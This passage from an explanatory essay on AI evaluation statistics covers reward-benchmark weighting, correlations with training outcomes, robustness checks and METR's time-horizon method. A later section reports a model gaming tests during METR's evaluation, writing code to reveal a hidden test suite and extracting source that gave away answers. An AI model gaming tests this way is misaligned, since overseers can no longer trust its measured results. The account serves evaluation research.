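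Weighting the domains equally also widens the error bar. For the top model, the three smallest domains contain 24% of the items but contribute 91% of the plain average's variance. Adding 300 questions on precise instructions would narrow the error bar a lot, while more Focus questions would hardly help.

Most RewardBench section scores are averages over items, but mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning despite having 447 and 984 pairs. The original overall score also gave half weight to a fifth section, made up of older datasets. Including that section puts the reward model RM-Mistral-7B ahead of the chat model StableLM 2 12B by 79.3 to 77.4, but excluding it puts StableLM ahead by 81.0 to 79.8. The original paper is the safer source for section sizes when recalculating these averages, because later papers sometimes get them wrong. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), for example,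 swaps the sizes of Safety and Reasoning.

None of these weights is right for every purpose. A developer who knows what the reward model will judge can use a usage-weighted average, as with capability gains. Frick and colleagues suggest looking at the weakest categories instead, since a language model in training can exploit any weakness. In their data, a low quantile of the category scores predicted later results better than the average. This would be risky with small categories. If a reward model's true accuracy were 80% in all six categories and each score had a standard error of 3 points, its lowest score would average about 76%.

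### Predicting what happens after selection or training

Developers care about benchmark accuracy mainly as a predictor of how well a reward model will work in use. Malik and colleagues first tested this prediction on best-of-n selection. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven evaluations, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. They also used 17 reward models in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train the same language model. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting language models through Chatbot Arena.

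An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r measured on n reward models comes from converting r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both results back. The PPO correlations below are calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues list for each reward model.

| Benchmark and outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
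| RewardBench 2, best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| The same, without three deliberately bad models | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| PPE, votes after preference optimisation | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |

The best-of-n result is the most convincing, though its interval is probably too narrow. The researchers trained 120 reward models from a handful of starting models, which means many of the 113 are likely to be closely related. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. This suggests that the correlation would be lower for stronger models.

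For PPO, the correlation is positive only when it includes three reward models that the researchers trained on reversed preferences, which score badly on everything. Among the other 14, higher scores went with worse results. The three highest scorers, at 69.5% to 72.6%, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different branch of the model family from the language model being trained. Language models trained with them averaged 54.5 to 56.4 on later tests, compared with 54.1 before training. Nine reward models from the same branch as the language model, trained on matching prompts, scored between 49.8% and 68.5%, and all produced language models that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark can therefore rule out very bad reward models, but a good match between the reward model and the language model matters more than the last 20 points of accuracy.

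The same three models make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes correlate at 0.89 across all 17 models, but at only 0.46 without those three.

PPE's correlation of 0.77 is just as fragile. On the hard prompts, for which Frick and colleagues publish every score, the correlation between accuracy and later Arena results is 0.71. It falls to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models, which did best on both. Four of PPE's nine authors also worked on Athene, and a shared idea of what Arena users like could have helped both projects. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures. If they had tried 49 unrelated ones (seven metrics in each of seven categories) on nine reward models, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 by luck would be about 31%. The actual metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it isn't negligible.

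The study had too few reward models, and more votes would not have helped much. The nine Arena results spanned 44 points, each with an interval of about 10 points either way, so the votes were already precise enough to separate the best from the worst. With a dozen reward models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.04 to 0.87. Narrowing that range to about 0.1 either way would take around 160 reward models.

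Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena results. This is limited evidence about RewardBench in general, because they picked their nine reward models from among its high scorers, and a correlation within such a narrow range can easily be weak or negative. More usefully, they found that different measures suit different jobs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of votes on hard prompts, yet it ranked 20 language models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, because its mistakes on single answers mostly averaged out over many votes. It could be a good tool for comparing language models, but the language model trained with it scored 1173 on the Arena, slightly below the 1178 it scored before that training.

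Lai and colleagues show that reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can have very different results when used in training. They compared two that write out their reasoning before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each supervised the training of the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but real performance improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The researchers attribute the difference to correct choices made for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer for its bullet points. Such choices made up 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2 and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. One pair of training runs can't establish the cause, and the measure relies on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons, judged whether the models' reasons matched them, and scored best.

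For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers can then train their own reward model from the language model they want to improve, on prompts like the ones they will use.

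## Testing how far a result depends on the analysis

Leaving out three of the 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' data reversed the correlation between benchmark scores and training results, and the confidence interval around the original figure did not show that this could happen. To check for this kind of dependence, an analyst can remove parts of the data one at a time, change each choice that another competent analyst might have made differently, run the method on simulated data with a known answer, and compare the method's predictions with held-out scores.

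### Removing one evaluation at a time

Pooling the log-odds gains in the running example again, without each evaluation in turn, gives:

| Left out | Pooled gain | 95% interval, DerSimonian–Laird | τ² | 95% interval, Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 0.12 | −0.36 to 1.37 |
| Coding set | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0 | −0.94 to 1.38 |
| Quiz | 0.78 | 0.42 to 1.15 | 0 | 0.02 to 1.55 |
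| Agent suite | 0.48 | −0.12 to 1.08 | 0.16 | −3.40 to 4.35 |

The pooled gain is positive in every row, but its size depends heavily on the mix of evaluations. A gain of 0.22 would take a model from 40% to 45%, while a gain of 0.78 would take the same model from 40% to 59%.

Removing data narrowed two of the DerSimonian–Laird intervals, which is suspicious. Without the coding set, the two remaining gains agree within their sampling error, so the method sets τ² to zero and treats the true gain as the same in every evaluation. Two gains are too few to support that conclusion. If the two evaluations were equally precise and their true gains differed a lot, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only 70% of the time. Hartung–Knapp allows for this uncertainty with a multiplier of 12.7, which makes most of its intervals too wide to be useful. Its interval without the quiz just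 excludes zero, but only because the coding and agent gains are closer together than we would expect from their error bars.

An evaluation that changes the result a lot may have faulty items, or it may be the only one that measures something users care about. The analyst should find out which before deciding whether to keep it, and report the result with and without it.

### Removing a handful of votes

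The same check works on the items within an evaluation. On the quiz, the new model correctly answered 90 questions that the old model missed, and missed 50 that the old model answered correctly. Erasing the net gain would require deleting 40 of the 1,000 questions, all from those 90. Deleting just 19 of them would make the paired interval include zero. This is a worst case, because random sampling would almost never leave out exactly those questions, but it shows that the conclusion depends on a small part of the data.

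Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this worst-case test to leaderboards that rank models with the Bradley–Terry model. Trying every possible deletion is impractical, because even the number of pairs among Chatbot Arena's 57,477 historical votes is about 1.65 billion. Their method instead estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and refits the whole ranking to see whether the order has really changed. The method can miss some reversals, but the refit confirms every one that it reports. These are the numbers of deletions that were enough to change first place:

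| Data | Votes or games | Deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena in this dataset were preview versions of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence on the scores because each vote pulls on them in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives the stronger model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

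Two votes could change the order only because the models were almost tied, so the result is weak evidence of a problem with the voting. The basketball data supports this interpretation, since nobody doubts who won those games. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are more robust because the benchmark uses expert raters and carefully written questions. But the rankings are also robust with an LLM judge, and MT-bench has only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

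An ordinary confidence interval for the gap between two models would reveal many such ties, but the removal test is still useful. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where bootstrap intervals showed a single leader, but that model lost this status after a small deletion. Their test takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and it identifies the votes responsible so that someone can read them.

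### Changing one choice at a time

Most analyses contain a dozen choices that could reasonably have gone another way. The developer in the running example had to choose a unit, an error formula and a pooling method, and decide whether to correct the quiz for guessing. Changing one choice and keeping the others fixed shows which of them matter:

| Change to the DerSimonian–Laird analysis | Pooled gain | 95% interval |
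|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Paired standard error for the quiz | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Quiz corrected for guessing | 0.51 | 0.06 to 0.97 |
| Hartung–Knapp interval | 0.50 | −0.36 to 1.37 |
| Same true gain on every evaluation | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.50 |

Pairing narrowed the quiz's own error bar by two fifths, but it barely changes the pooled error, which comes mostly from real variation between evaluations. The pooling method matters far more. Testing this early can keep an analyst from first spending a week on the guessing correction.

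Some choices interact, so changing them one at a time can miss a combination that reverses the result. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations, few enough to run them all. The spread of the 16 results isn't a confidence interval, because they all come from the same sample. The analyst shouldn't average them if some rest on worse assumptions than others. Listing the defensible options before seeing any results helps, because an option tends to look more defensible once it has produced a welcome result.

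### Simulating data with a known answer

An analyst can't check whether a real interval contains the true value, but can check how often the procedure produces intervals that do on simulated data. For the running example, a program would start from chosen true values, say an average gain of 0.5 and a τ of 0.35. It would draw a true gain for each of the three evaluations, generate scores on 1,000 questions, 200 problems and 40 tasks, and run the whole analysis on them, including any choice of method that the analyst would have made after looking at the data. Over many repetitions, the share of intervals that contain 0.5 estimates the coverage.

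If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 2.2 points with 100 repetitions and 0.7 points with 1,000. The analyst should also repeat the simulation with other values of τ, because the true value is unknown and a method that works well at 0.1 may work badly at 0.7.

The simulated data must include the features that the analysis might handle wrongly. Suppose the quiz's 1,000 questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, which makes the true standard error 1.48 times the usual one. If the program generates questions in those groups, the usual 95% interval will contain the true accuracy only 81% of the time. If it generates independent questions, the interval will contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time, and the simulation won't reveal the problem.

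### Predicting scores that the analysis has not used

An analyst can also use the omitted data as a test. Without the coding set, the pooled gain was 0.22 and τ² was zero, which predicts a gain of 0.22 on the coding set too. The measured gain was 0.81. The standard error of the difference is √(0.098² + 0.204²), or 0.23, so the prediction missed by 2.6 standard errors. The narrow interval of 0.03 to 0.41 was therefore a poor guide to the gain on the coding set.

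With more data, the analyst can use cross-validation, which means holding out each part of the data in turn, predicting it from the rest, and averaging the errors. Two common measures of error for pass-or-fail results are the squared error and the logarithmic penalty. If the method gave a 90% chance of success and the model failed, the squared error is 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. The logarithmic penalty penalizes overconfidence more because it grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty.

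Similar items should be held out together. If four versions of a task stay in the data while the fifth is held out, the method can predict the fifth from the other four, and the test gives little evidence of how well it would predict new kinds of task. Even when similar items are held out together, the test covers only the range of the existing data. Two methods that predict held-out tasks of up to ten hours equally well can give completely different predictions for hundred-hour tasks.

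### How METR estimates a time horizon

Analysts have applied these checks to METR's time horizons. The headline figure for each model is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR publishes its code and data, and outside analysts have reworked them. The figures for the newest models depend heavily on the method of analysis.

METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length, t, is the time that a skilled person takes to complete it. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

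P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve also gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values close to those for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1 instead, it would be 3 hours.

When fitting the curve, METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR computes the error bar with a three-level bootstrap, which draws families at random with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. It refits the curve to each resampled dataset, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Because a resampled dataset can omit or repeat whole families, the interval includes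 uncertainty about which tasks the suite happens to contain.

The resulting intervals are wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors writes in a METR note on its limitations that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results did little to limit how high the estimate could go. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

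### What changes when the method changes

In March 2026, METR published a review of its own modelling assumptions. It followed the discovery of a mistake in the curve fitting, and it tried one alternative after another on the same data:

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a mistaken penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
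| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0 to 60% possible) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50% possible) |
| Drop the family weights, or the shortest tasks | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

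The penalty, known as regularisation, was a term in the fitting software that favoured small values of the slope, β. METR removed its effect on March 3. For strong models, the penalty raised the 50% horizon. Suppose the data show that a model solves 80% of tasks lasting 1.2 hours, but contain few tasks long enough to locate the 50% point directly. A slope of 0.60 then puts the 50% horizon at 12.1 hours, while a slope of 0.66, a tenth steeper, puts it at 9.8 hours, about a fifth lower. For weak models, the penalty lowered the 50% horizon.

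The choice of curve matters for a similar reason. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, perhaps through a slip. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives a one-minute task a 0.14% chance of failure, while a slope of 0.6 gives it 1.9%. A few such failures therefore make the fitted slope shallower, which stretches the curve over longer tasks and raises the 50% horizon. The review tested this by turning all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

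Removing the 34 public tasks from the 228, which leaves only private ones, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four long machine-learning research tasks account for most of that drop, and so for several hours of the headline figure. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on these tasks between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the gain may well be real.

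The review's author worried most about noise in the task lengths. Around 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task, METR relies on an estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, since an extreme value in noisy data is usually partly due to chance. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from METR's dataset in which the easy version of a task is listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

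The review estimated the effect of the noise with a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise and measures how the result changes. For Opus 4.6 under the standard curve, doubling the variance of the noise raised the horizon by 56% on average. Removing the original noise should therefore divide the horizon by 1.56, a cut of 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is uncertain because individual simulations ranged from no rise to a rise of 150%, and because the method extrapolates the trend to a noise level for which no data exist.

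Cross-validation helps choose between the curves. When the review held out one family at a time, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions. Under that curve, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8.4 hours. The original curve did nearly as well, so the shared-slope curve is only mildly preferable.

### How reassuring the review is

The review concludes that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of method, often by a factor of two in each direction. The second conclusion seems right. The first is only weakly reassuring, because an interval from 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include very different estimates. Nearly all of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon of the newest models. When the review combined private tasks, a correction for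 noise and a curve that allows for occasional slips, Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 9 minutes, less than half the published figure and close to the bottom of the interval. If several of these corrections are needed, the published estimate is too high, and drawing more samples from the same suite would not reveal it.

The bootstrap also covers only tasks like those already in the suite. METR's note on limitations reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision, so changing the domain can shift the estimate by far more than the width of the interval. Even within the suite, there can be very few tasks of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025.

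*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. One new task required models to design evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A broader suite directly addresses the largest source of uncertainty, but it also changes the estimand, so a model's old and new horizons may not be comparable.

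METR could usefully add a coverage simulation. This would generate results on the real list of tasks for hypothetical models with true horizons of 4, 12 and 40 hours, then check how often the bootstrap intervals contain those values. The results near the edge of the suite would be the most interesting, because the intervals are widest and the curve has the least data there.

### Human times and the speed of progress

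*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR uses only successful human attempts. Counting the failed ones as evidence that a task is long, one of the few reasonable changes that raise the estimates, increased horizons by 28–47%.

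Even the type of average affects the result. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean, which METR uses, is 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours, or 25% higher. According to METR's note, the typical difference is also 25%.

The doubling time of horizons is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. For example, if the best models' horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, it doubles three times, or once every four months. If the true values were half as large, it would go from 30 minutes to 4 hours, which is also three doublings. Readers who refitted METR's data with other curves, in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, also found that the trend remained exponential.

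Errors that grow with task length do change the doubling time. If the 1 hour is right but the 8 hours should be 5, the doubling time is 5.2 months, not 4. This could happen if METR's estimates were consistently too high for long tasks that nobody completed. The opposite error would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be less than 4 months. ErnestScribbler could not tell from the public data whether METR had done this, and asked METR for more data.

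*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Letting the data determine the shape of this relation predicted held-out results better than assuming a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can therefore double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily.

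### One model, three treatments of cheating

Some choices matter so much that no single interval is useful. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run through its standard harness. In one case, the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, the model extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

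| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, so there was almost no data to keep the curve low at that end.

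Each treatment estimates something different. Counting cheating attempts as failures measures how much the model accomplishes within the rules, but the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program by any means, which could interest someone studying security but has little to do with software work.

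METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This seems the right response to a result that varies by a factor of at least 24. If METR had published only the standard figure, readers would have seen an ordinary-looking interval of 5 to 40 hours.

### Four growth curves and the 80% horizon

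A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the forum LessWrong, changed several assumptions at once. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on its length plus a random amount. That random amount is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

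The reanalysis also fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to METR's steady doubling, two accelerate, and the last levels off. All four fitted the existing results almost equally well, with the same average squared error of 0.067 for predicted success, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off hardly ever reaches month-long tasks, while the others all eventually do. A researcher from METR replied that the shapes other than the straight line would probably not fit the record back to 2019. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four curves still scored about the same. Until results from more models are available, the forecast depends mainly on which curve the analyst finds plausible.

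The 80% horizon caused more disagreement, partly because it has two meanings. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are easier, with a 95% chance of success, and half are harder, with a 47% chance, the model's overall success rate on one-hour tasks is 71%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour under the first definition but shorter under the second.

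For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at around 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes. The METR researcher answered that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits one curve to every attempt at every task, hard or easy. If so, the two analyses were meant to measure the same thing, but their estimates of 5 and 42 minutes differed by a factor of about eight.

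The statistician Alexander Barry, who does some work with METR, agreed that the second definition is the right one. But his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths are only estimates, including most of the 30 longest. His model handled these tasks separately, while the reanalysis treated their lengths as exact, so a badly estimated length would make a task's difficulty look surprising and pull the 80% horizon down.

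His explanation fits the March review, in which correcting for noisy lengths raised the 80% horizon. It suggests the 5-minute figure is too low but doesn't establish the right one. METR's own estimate is also weak here, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit the 80% point independently. As a result, better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

### What others need to repeat the checks

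Each check needs different information, and an average with an error bar is not enough for any of them:

| Check | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Removing data | The result of every attempt on every item, with labels for the model, the item and its group |
| Changing choices | The analysis code, every exclusion, and both the original and final grade of each disputed attempt |
| Simulating coverage | The full statistical model, any priors, and what the interval procedure resampled |
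| Predicting held-out scores | Model versions, test dates, and which data the analyst used to tune the method |

The report should also state the estimand, the harness, the prompts, the number of runs and any limit on time or tokens. For example, METR's March review says that models typically attempt each task eight times, while its tracking page says six. Both may be correct for different models, but someone simulating the procedure would need to know how many attempts each model made.

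Analysts should list the alternative analyses they tried, including those that didn't change the result, and say which choices they made before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they chose their pooled analysis late, so readers can give it less weight than the main outcome.

Evaluators can keep test items secret, to stop developers from training on them, and still let others reanalyze the results. They can replace the names of private tasks with codes and publish each task's results, length and group. That is enough to rerun METR's curve fitting, but not to check whether a task is faulty.

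Commercial secrecy is harder to work around. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* gives METR's overall judgement of the speed-up as a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot drop a benchmark, change the starting date or refit the trend. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When data have to stay private, such a table at least shows readers which conclusions they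 are taking on trust.
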